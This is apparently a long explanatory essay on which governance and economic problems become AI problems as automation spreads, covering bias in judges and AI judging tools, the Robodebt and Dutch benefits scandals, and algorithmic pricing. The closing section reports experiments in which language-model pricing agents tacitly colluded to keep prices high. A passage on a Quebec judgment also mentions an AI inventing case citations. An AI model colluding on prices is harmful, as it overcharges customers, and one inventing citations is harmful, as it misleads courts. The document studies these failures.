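# Which Governance and Economic Problems Become AI Problems as Automation Spreads

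## What it means to call something an AI problem

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software, whether or not the software learns. When it spreads through a domain such as driving, price setting or criminal justice, some of the domain's existing problems change so much that AI researchers or AI law must deal with them. Others stay roughly the same and remain work for economists, lawyers and voters. People who fund research or write laws have to tell the two kinds apart, and they disagree on how.

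Biased court decisions make a good first case because researchers have measured the bias of human judges and of software on the same material. In an experiment published in 2016 by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges each decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the precedent, an earlier ruling, supported upholding the conviction or reversing it. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the war and later helped run a reconciliation commission, others about one who mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, yet the judges upheld the conviction more often for the unpleasant defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

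In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. The model's rulings followed the precedent and did not vary significantly with the defendant's character. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was likeable, the model upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40 per cent of the time.

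Human judges also differ from one another. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After setting aside the cases that no simple formula explained, they found that a short formula reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the magistrates, but the formula differed between magistrates. On similar cases, a magistrate ruled consistently 76 per cent of the time, while two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

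Suppose a court whose decisions were biased before it used any software now hands them to a program, and the program's decisions are biased too. Whether the court has an AI problem or the same problem it had before depends on what "AI problem" means. In 2020, a short exchange between three researchers about a particular picture of advanced AI showed how many things the term can mean.

### AI as a collection of services

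*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the tasks that AI performs and treats AI as a set of services. Earlier writers on the long-term risks of AI had usually imagined an advanced system as a single mind-like agent with its own goals. A translation service, for example, takes a text in one language, returns it in another and stops. It might draw on enormous knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well and still have no aims that outlast the task.

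High-level services employ and coordinate lower-level ones, both in human organisations and in software. A self-driving car, for example, contains separate components for perception, planning and guidance. Some services develop other services. AI research is itself a collection of tasks, so software can gradually take over that work too. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a pool of services that together can perform nearly any task, or develop the means to perform it, although no single program does everything.

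Drexler argued that such a pool need not behave like one powerful agent. Each component can be rational, in the technical sense of acting as though it maximised some measure of value, without the whole system maximising anything. A market made up of profit-seeking firms, for example, has no goal of its own. He granted that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* took up this open question under the name "ecosystems of AI services", for a world in which no single agent has enough power to take over.

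In *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, Vojta Kovarik (2020) introduced a longer document that tried to turn this picture into a research programme. He broadened the picture to include AI well short of comprehensive services, as well as services that people perform. He expected even very advanced AI services to be deeply entangled with human ones, and one can view a human institution as a cluster of services. A system of services, in this wider sense, is a set of connected task-performing units, some run by AI and some by people.

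In a criminal court, a pretrial officer screens the defendant, a program may compute a risk score, lawyers argue, a magistrate decides, and a higher court hears appeals. Software can change the outcome of a case without replacing the magistrate.

Kovarik observed that many problems with AI services would be automated versions of ones that other fields had already studied, and he advised people who knew both AI and one of those fields to work out the connections. For example, if a state automated its police, parts of law would seem to fall under AI. The document's list of research questions therefore included unemployment, system maintenance, blackmail, errors that affect many services at once, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker extracts secrets from incidental traces such as a program's running time.

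### The exchange under Kovarik's post

Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of new research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to the list in a comment under Kovarik's post. Most of the questions seemed to him part of a larger one, "how do you design a good society that can handle technological development", and not specific to AI. He did not think the questions were unimportant, but he would look to economists and political theorists rather than AI researchers to work on many of them, and he would not call that work technical AI alignment.

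Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that the resemblance was the main point of the services picture. It turns questions about AI safety into questions about making a good society, except that its members may now all be AI systems. Human societies did not produce good outcomes for everyone by default. Making them work took much effort and many failures, and people who build societies of AIs might learn from that record. Shah agreed that somebody should think about this, but repeated that it need not be AI researchers.

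Dennis went further, arguing that writing laws, norms and contracts for AI systems would not be enough, because somebody also has to build systems that interact with one another as people do where laws and contracts exist. He thought there was no hope of building such systems without understanding how AI systems will interact.

Kovarik suspected that Dennis and Shah had different situations in mind. Dennis seemed to mean the parts of a system that consist mostly or only of AI. Kovarik thought AI researchers were indispensable for those parts, working with experts from the domain being automated. Shah seemed to mean the mostly human parts, which have to keep functioning while automation goes on around them. Kovarik gave the example of unemployment, and he would not look for AI researchers to work on that either.

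In a side note, he speculated that once AI can automate a domain, many of the domain's problems that now have nothing to do with AI could turn into "somewhat-AI problems", and that AI researchers might even have to take them on. He gave no argument for this.

Kovarik conceded that the list might be too broad and too loosely tied to AI, but he defended including unemployment, arguing that a country should avoid civil war while it is trying to finish building general AI. He also pointed to technical items that Shah's draft summary had left out, such as stopping errors from spreading between services. Shah accepted that point and rewrote his newsletter entry, but he still held that many different fields could best tackle the questions, and that they were not important for AI researchers in particular.

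### Three tests

Kovarik's diagnosis, that Shah and Dennis were looking at different parts of the system, seems right but is incomplete. They were also using different criteria for what makes something an AI problem, sometimes two in the same conversation. When Shah complained that the questions were not specific to AI, he was judging them by where a problem comes from. When he brought up economists, he was judging by who has the skill to work on it, and a problem can come from AI and still need an economist. Dennis argued partly from skill and partly from what has to change, namely the AI systems themselves. Kovarik wrote that most of the listed problems would grow as AI services multiplied, or would acquire important twists, which is also a claim about origin.

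None of the three set these criteria apart. The following names and definitions are this reference's own sorting:

- **Cause test:** a problem is an AI problem if it would be absent, or much smaller, had people done the same work.
- **Remedy test:** a problem is an AI problem if solving it requires a change in how people build, train or deploy AI systems.
- **Expertise test:** a problem is an AI problem if people without technical knowledge of AI cannot solve it.

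One problem can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives an example, though for another purpose. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments watched only a few high-value suspects, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour needed, so mass surveillance by AI easily passes the cause test. It also passes the remedy test, since a ban changes how governments deploy the software. But a legislature can write that ban without knowing how the software works, so mass surveillance is not an AI problem by the expertise test.

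The example also shows that the remedy test is loose. Almost any rule about AI changes how it is deployed somewhere, so the test separates cases best when a remedy has to change a system's design or training.

### The tests in the courtroom

On the cause test, biased judging in general is not an AI problem, because people often judge with bias without AI. In the war crimes experiment, replacing judges with software removed the particular bias under study. However, the experiment included only 31 judges, and the hundred runs of one model were not independent in the way that a hundred judges would be. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had decided much as the model did, and Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge.

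*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared language models with human benchmarks on two biases. The models showed less of the halo effect, the tendency to let a person's prestige influence other judgements about them. They showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to credit people with better character because somebody has wronged them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took Chinese criminal judgments, altered one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was open to the public, and had 16 models propose sentences. They found inconsistency and bias across the models. They also distinguish between faults that models may inherit from human behaviour and faults peculiar to language models, such as those that depend on "temperature", the setting for how much randomness goes into the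 output. Only the faults peculiar to language models clearly pass the cause test.

A fault in a Quebec judgment also counts as an AI problem. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes how a judge there used AI to write the judgment, which cited cases that did not exist.

Automation also changes how errors spread, though this is less visible. Harris County's magistrates disagreed so much that a defendant's outcome depended on who was sitting. Two of them, whom Manchanda and colleagues call Judge 4 and Judge 9, ruled differently in 94 per cent of the cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. One program for the whole county would remove that disagreement, but it would repeat any mistake about young defendants in every courtroom. Drexler counts shared learning among the strengths of AI, because developers with N copies in use gather a given amount of experience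 in 1/N of the time and can correct all the copies together. Until somebody notices an error, however, all the copies have it. One bias applied 22,361 times is therefore a different problem from the varied biases of 21 magistrates, even if the average defendant fares no worse.

The cause test also has a weakness. It compares software with human work, but some human work was effectively automated before software arrived. People could depart from their instructions but rarely did, because they stood to lose by it.

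The remedy test has more mixed results, and the best evidence comes from risk scores, which many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research. Most of the instruments, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, appear to rest on ordinary statistics rather than machine learning. Developers can try to reduce bias in such a tool by cleaning the data, adding a fairness constraint during training, or adjusting the results afterwards.

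There is a limit to what any of this can achieve, and a small invented example shows why. Take 100 defendants from group A, of whom 50 would reoffend, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would. A tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B as high risk. In both groups 60 per cent of the flagged people do reoffend (30 and 12), which satisfies a standard that researchers call predictive parity. In both groups the tool also catches 60 per cent of the actual reoffenders. But it has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 harmless people in A, which is 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in B, which is 10 per cent. In general,

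false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

where p is the share of the group that would reoffend, v the share of flagged people who do, and t the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. If v and t are equal across groups and p is not, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false accusations at all. A developer can choose which inequality to accept but cannot train it away. Nor does the arithmetic depend on a computer. It holds for a magistrate who sorts defendants by hunch.

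A better risk score may not lead to better decisions, because judges decide how to use it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study which found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but followed it less over time. According to that study, removing bias from the scores does not necessarily remove it from how they are used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the same research that black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the tool's advice.

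In a simulation with New York bail data, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also reducing racial disparities. The simulation assumed that the court would follow the algorithm. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly. The trial deserves more weight on the question of remedies because it measured what judges did with the recommendations.

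Some of the remedy lies outside the court. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examined how long defendants with COMPAS scores went before reoffending. Over short periods, it found no racial disparity among people in the same risk group. It suggests that outcomes over longer periods may be shaped by housing, employment and social support, which changing the score would not alter.

By the expertise test, the court's problem falls mostly to people outside AI. Choosing between the two kinds of fairness above takes some arithmetic and then a moral judgement. Legal scholars have argued for a century over whether judges should feel sympathy, and Posner and Saran suspect that the case for AI judges depends more on such questions than on progress in AI.

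Courts have also written their own rules. After the incident with the invented cases, Lee reports, Quebec's courts jointly barred judges from using generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence or decide an outcome. Judges may still use it to translate or polish text they have written themselves. In Shenzhen, an AI system has assisted in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, and the guiding rule is that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Courts have also applied existing doctrine to AI use. One court granted judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, to a judge who allegedly relied wholly on AI for an order, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

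AI researchers still have to find out why the bias arises and how to train against it, which is a narrower problem but a hard one. Hu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on its fairness, so courts cannot simply wait for bigger or newer models. Hu's team also needed legal experts to decide which facts should be irrelevant to a sentence, which is the collaboration Kovarik described.

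His side-note about time also looks plausible for courts, though this depends on whether a human judge still decides. While one does, most remedies work through the judge. If a court let software issue rulings alone, the judge's habits would stop mattering, and the same bias could be removed only by changing the software or no longer using it.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

A further distinction, between direct and social alignment, applies across the three tests. "Alignment" usually means that an AI system pursues the goals people want it to pursue, and Korinek and Balwit ask which people. A system has direct alignment if it does what its operator wants, and social alignment if its effects are acceptable to everyone it affects. The two differ mostly because of externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who took no part in the decision.

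In one example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users of a social network engaged. It works, but it also sharply increases political polarisation, and when Mark finds out he changes nothing. The system has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The system now fails direct alignment as well, because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he wanted. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the code.

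Acceptability to everyone is a demanding standard, and Korinek and Balwit use only a partial ordering of a society's preferences. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about B and C. A system is then socially misaligned only if it goes against the preferences people agree on. Korinek and Balwit do not assume that a society has a complete ranking for a machine to follow, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in general, the only way to combine individual preferences into a consistent ranking without such problems is to let one person dictate.

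If a county wants its court's tool to flag defendants with equal reliability in both groups, and the tool does so, the system is directly aligned. But harmless people in group A are falsely flagged four times as often as those in group B, a harm they had no say in. Whether the tool is socially misaligned depends on whether society has agreed which matters more, equally reliable flags or equal rates of false flags. If it has not, the tool violates no settled preference, and the choice between the two still has to be made politically.

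Failures of direct alignment call mainly for better engineering. When a system satisfies its operator but harms other people, Korinek and Balwit propose prohibitions, taxes and rights to sue, most of which apply to the operator. They also want some rules to apply to AI systems directly, partly because bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than in the separate decisions of many loan officers.

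The same holds for judges. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a reader would not have found the bias. With the model, Posner and Saran could rerun the case with only the defendant changed. A court could require that check before using any such program, but a sitting judge cannot decide the same case afresh a hundred times.

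## Benefit offices that already worked like machines

The cause test involves considering what would have happened if people had done the same work. In some offices, they would have done just what the software did. Kovarik argued that many services performed by people are effectively automated in this way.

Kovarik starts with ordinary choices that are easy to predict. A customer at a cash machine can type any number but will almost certainly type the PIN, so an observer can treat the outcome as settled in advance. A service that chains many such outcomes together behaves much like a machine. For most practical purposes, a supermarket cashier might as well be a robot. Such services usually run on explicit instructions, though incentives can have the same effect. Kovarik remembered a lecturer who, half asleep, copied someone else's algebra textbook onto the whiteboard, presumably to save preparation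 time.

In Kovarik's account, how closely an institution resembles a machine depends on three things. The first is the stakes, since people may break a rule if they think the matter is important enough. The second is what a person stands to lose by deviating. The third is how many people would have to deviate together, because one person's refusal seldom changes what the whole institution does.

Some dangers of AI depend on software being easy to copy and much faster than people. Others arise only because the output is fixed in advance. A robot told to keep walking straight will walk off a cliff, and Kovarik remarked that people also seem happy to keep walking if paid a little for each step. He was sceptical of human oversight for a similar reason. Someone who notices a fault has to spend time reporting it, while the benefit goes to strangers.

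Only some remedies work on both people and machines. An operator can restore an earlier version of a faulty program or fit a robot with an off switch, and neither is possible or ethical with employees. Employees, however, can refuse an instruction they think is seriously wrong. One remedy that works on both is holding orchestra auditions behind a screen, which reduces the bias of human and robot jurors.

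Kovarik raised two objections to his own argument. The first is that lessons from automated systems can help with human institutions only once somebody understands automated systems, and so far nobody does. The second is that knowing an institution is effectively automated does not reveal what rules it follows in practice, or what consequences staff would face for departing from them. The second objection matters more for the cause test, which depends on knowing what the staff would have done. An Australian benefits scheme is useful here because a public inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents about it.

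### Income averaging in Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. DHS paid the benefits, through a service called Centrelink, and a separate Department of Social Services (DSS) looked after policy. A royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, explains how DHS arrived at a debt:

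1. The tax office gave DHS the income that a recipient's employers had reported for a financial year.
2. A program compared this figure with the income the recipient had declared to DHS.
3. If the two differed, DHS told the recipient to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
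5. If the average was more than a recipient could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, DHS treated that fortnight's benefit as overpaid and set about recovering the money, in some cases with a 10 per cent penalty.

By law, however, entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

Take a person who earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. The person truthfully declares zero for each fortnight on benefits. The employer gives the tax office only the yearly total, so the program assigns 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 to every fortnight. The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recipient may earn A$200 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The calculation is then

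false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200,

although the person owes nothing.

The errors do not cancel over the year. Averaging also understates the person's income in the fortnights they worked, but they claimed no benefit then, so there is nothing to credit. With exact employment dates, the program would have assigned all the income to those fortnights and found no debt, but employers did not have to report any period more precise than the financial year. Students were vulnerable to these errors because, as an analysis on Austaxpolicy points out, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

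Answering the letter did not always help. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it. Others needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although DHS had advised people on its website to keep them for six months.

### The scale, the law and the compensation

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files individually, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and from September 2016 DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

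DSS's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the law would have to change. Within weeks the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Greggery, who was senior counsel assisting the commission, recalls in *Justice for Robodebt* (2023) that no official could clearly explain the reversal.

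The scheme lasted until two recipients challenged it in the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded the second case, *Amato*, shortly before the hearing, and the court made a declaration consistent with that advice.

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million, which recipients received in 2022. After that settlement, the royal commission found that officials had tried to mislead investigations, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement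 approved*. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's cost to the government, before the new settlement, at A$565 million.

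### Why staff and officials did not stop it

The best evidence that the office already worked like a machine is the manual version DHS ran in 2015, before the online system existed. Services Australia lists it as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG, "pay as you go", is Australia's system of taxing wages). Employees handled the cases, but when a recipient did not respond, they still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt.

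Some of them saw the problem. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that averaging would create debts where none existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", she wrote, in a message quoted in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). DHS went ahead with the online system that year. In 2017 Taylor emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but Campbell's office practically ignored the email, according to Greggery.

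Objecting was unpleasant as well as ineffective. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that intimidating senior leaders had left employees feeling unable to raise risks. Other public servants told the royal commission that they had felt silenced, and some resigned, but the instructions for those who stayed did not change. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, testified that staff had not been trained to review averaged debts, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023).

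Even people with the authority to overrule DHS could do so only one case at a time. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because average income does not prove what a person actually earned. DHS corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In *Masterton*, the earlier of the two Federal Court cases, DHS similarly tried to end the case by recalculating the debt and reducing it to zero. It could not do that in *Amato*. This fits Kovarik's point about coordination well, since the scheme ended only when a court was about to rule on the method itself.

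His point about stakes needs qualifying, because high stakes make deviation more likely only if the person who would have to deviate feels them. The stakes were very high for recipients, some of whom went without food or died by suicide, but much lower for the officials who could have changed course. Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, described officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences.

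The department's leaders fit the idea of effective automation less well. The Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times, sometimes by misleading others. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found serious corrupt conduct by two and cleared four, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. One of the two, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while preparing the Cabinet submission.

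Most of the officials whom the Australian Public Service Commission examined seem to have done something more passive than deliberately deceiving colleagues to keep a policy alive. They focused on the single objective of delivering savings, and almost all of them failed to challenge the scheme as concerns grew.

Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The commission wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and a public body to audit automated decisions. Publication helps whether staff or software apply the rules, because a lawyer can spot unlawful averaging in a staff manual as well as in software. Most of the other recommendations concern people, including government lawyers, department heads and managers who should listen to frontline staff. A fully automated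 office couldn't adopt that last remedy because it has no frontline staff.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning, so we can compare the harm from the learned model with the harm from the rules around it.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it scored new applications with a risk model trained on past ones, and staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these reviewers received no explanation of why a score was high. For a time the model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory.

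But the consequences of a review depended on the law and on how officials and judges read it. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. It later acknowledged it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

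Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €11,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes €1,000. The parent can prove paying only €800. Under a proportional rule, the benefit shrinks in line with the proven costs, to 10,000 × (10,800 / 11,000), or about €9,818, and the parent repays €182. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent repays €10,000, about 55 times as much, although the risk score is the same in both cases.

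A family's expected loss can be written as

expected loss = P(review) × P(fault found, given a review) × amount reclaimed.

The model mainly affected the chance that a family would be reviewed. If the number of reviewers is fixed, a biased model shifts reviews from some families to others without increasing the total number of reviews. A model that is good at finding faulty paperwork also raises the chance that a review finds a fault. The law determined how much a family then had to repay. If the authority had picked files at random but kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have ruined families over small gaps in their records, though it would have discriminated less in selecting them. With the same model and a proportional rule, non-Dutch parents would still have faced unfair scrutiny, but many would have lost hundreds of euros instead of thousands.

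Officials also caused much of the harm to families without using the model. A team of fraud investigators treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects, and in 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a single agency. A government advisory committee later called the tax authority's conduct in that case "institutional bias". In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised compensating these parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

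It is also unclear whether machine learning caused all of the model's discrimination. An official could have written a rule by hand that sent foreign parents' files for review first. The learned model made the discrimination harder to detect, because a reviewer who saw only a score had little chance of noticing that nationality had raised it. Robodebt's debt notices were equally unhelpful, but only because DHS did not explain its arithmetic.

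### How much came from automation, AI and policy

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission as calling automation, "removing the human element", a key factor in the harm that Robodebt did. Automation is a convincing explanation for the number of victims, but a much less convincing one for the error itself. An employee who averaged the same income under the same instructions would have produced the same false debt, as the manual version of 2015 showed.

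At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, DHS would have needed 43 years to get through 866,857 cases. That comparison probably makes the case against automation look stronger than it is, since the old reviews were slow because officers checked the facts. A government determined to average incomes could have hired clerks to do it quickly. DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers anyway when the online system failed.

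The software alone caused some of the harm. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. When DHS removed double-counted income from Masterton's debt, only about A$700 was left, and DHS later reduced that to zero. Software can also keep applying a rule after it has changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a later Australian case in which parliament changed the law on cancelling benefits but the automated system was not updated. The fault in that case was in the automation and not the law, the reverse of Robodebt's main defect.

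None of this required AI, if AI means software that learns. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions are older than AI and often just apply a formula. They still raise many of the same concerns about error and accountability as AI does.

The cause test therefore needs a more exact comparison than "people doing the same work". Robodebt's software caused nearly all the false debts if the alternative is an officer who telephones the employer. If the alternative is a clerk under orders to average income, the software mainly increased the number of false debts and added errors of its own. Assigning each cause a percentage of the harm would be misleading in either case because the causes multiply one another. The same automation would have been fairly harmless with a lawful formula, and the unlawful formula would have hurt far fewer people if staff had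 applied it at the old pace.

Isolating the harm due to AI requires comparing each system with simpler software under the same policy. By that comparison, AI caused none of the harm in Robodebt. In the Dutch scandal, it accounts for some of the discrimination in who came under review and the difficulty of detecting it, but very little of the money that families had to repay.

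## Price setting by software

When competing firms let software set their prices, customers can end up overpaying even though no manager at any of the firms chose that outcome. In both benefits scandals, by contrast, officials had chosen or defended the rule that caused most of the harm. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and they described it long before software could bring it about.

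### How rivals keep prices high without agreeing

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either could win customers by cutting its price, but each owner can see the other's sign. If each expects the other to match a cut within the hour, then each expects a cut to bring only an hour of extra business, followed by thin margins for both. Both owners may therefore leave their prices alone without ever discussing it.

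American antitrust law mostly leaves such owners alone. The Sherman Act, the main federal statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require an agreement between independent actors. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp calls this a major obstacle to enforcement in markets with few sellers. The worry predates AI, and he quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms which learn from experience will "sooner or later" act as though they had combined.

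The requirement also has a practical justification. A judge can order competitors to stop meeting or exchanging price lists. To forbid tacit collusion, the judge would have to either order the station owner to ignore the price posted across the road or decide what petrol should cost.

Whether tacit collusion lasts depends on how much a firm gains by cutting its price and how soon its rival finds out. Suppose a firm earns C a month while both firms hold the high price, D while it undercuts a rival that has not yet noticed, and N once both charge the competitive price, with D > C > N. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar received a month from now. The rival notices a price cut after k months, and both firms then charge the competitive price permanently.

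Holding the high price is worth

C + dC + d²C + ... = C / (1 − d).

Cutting the price brings D for k months and N ever after, which is worth

[D(1 − d^k) + N·d^k] / (1 − d).

Holding is at least as good as cutting if C ≥ D(1 − d^k) + N·d^k, or, rearranged,

d^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

If monthly profits are D = 22, C = 15 and N = 10, the right-hand side is 7/12, or about 0.583. With d at 0.95 and a rival that takes 12 months to notice a price cut, the left-hand side is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. Cutting the price is then worth about 310 and holding it 300, so collusion fails. If the rival notices after one month, the left-hand side is 0.95, cutting is worth 212, and collusion holds. In this example, collusion holds for delays of up to ten months. Faster monitoring alone changes the result, since costs, customers and patience are the same throughout.

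Faster software could also work against collusion, because customers can use it to compare prices, and a price cut earns more when more customers notice it. But with the one-month delay, cutting prices would be profitable only if D exceeded 110, more than seven times the collusive profit. The software that shortens the delay can be a script that copies rivals' prices from their websites every hour, without learning anything. This part of the problem therefore comes from automation rather than AI, by the same comparison with simpler software as in the Robodebt case.

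The formula assumes that the punishment never ends. A shorter price war deters less, so firms must be more patient to keep prices up. A larger limitation is that the condition shows only when collusion can last. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes firms could sustain but does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach, so researchers have had to find that out by experiment.

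### Experiments with learning programs

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the experiment on which most later ones are modelled. They had two pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates what each price will earn in the long run, given recent prices, and corrects the estimate after every period. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms about 1.93. The programs were not given this information and could not communicate, but after enough practice they settled above the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut by charging low prices for a while before returning to the high price.

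Sceptics doubted that pricing programs would collude in real markets, partly because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether the programs coordinate at all, because similar prices can arise when a program stops trying alternatives too early.

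Fish and colleagues tested language models, which come already trained, by putting two agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market. They told each agent in plain words to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Each agent could see past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Neither was told how demand worked or that its competitor was a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

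The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a firm can sell more by pricing below its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but under the first the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. Garra (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and notes that agents with the first version already understood that lower prices sell more. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. A manager could therefore raise prices by telling an agent to focus on long-run profit, which no regulator would object to.

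To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues ran an experiment that would be impossible with people. They reset a finished run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes with notes from another run about the need to avoid a price war, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices, so the notes about price wars were one cause of the pricing, not just a commentary on it. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

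People reason this way too. Fish and colleagues discuss research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers overestimated the gains from undercutting and earned less. Tacit collusion is therefore not unique to AI on the cause test. But a shop owner who would have undercut competitors can now rent an agent that reasons like the more skilled managers.

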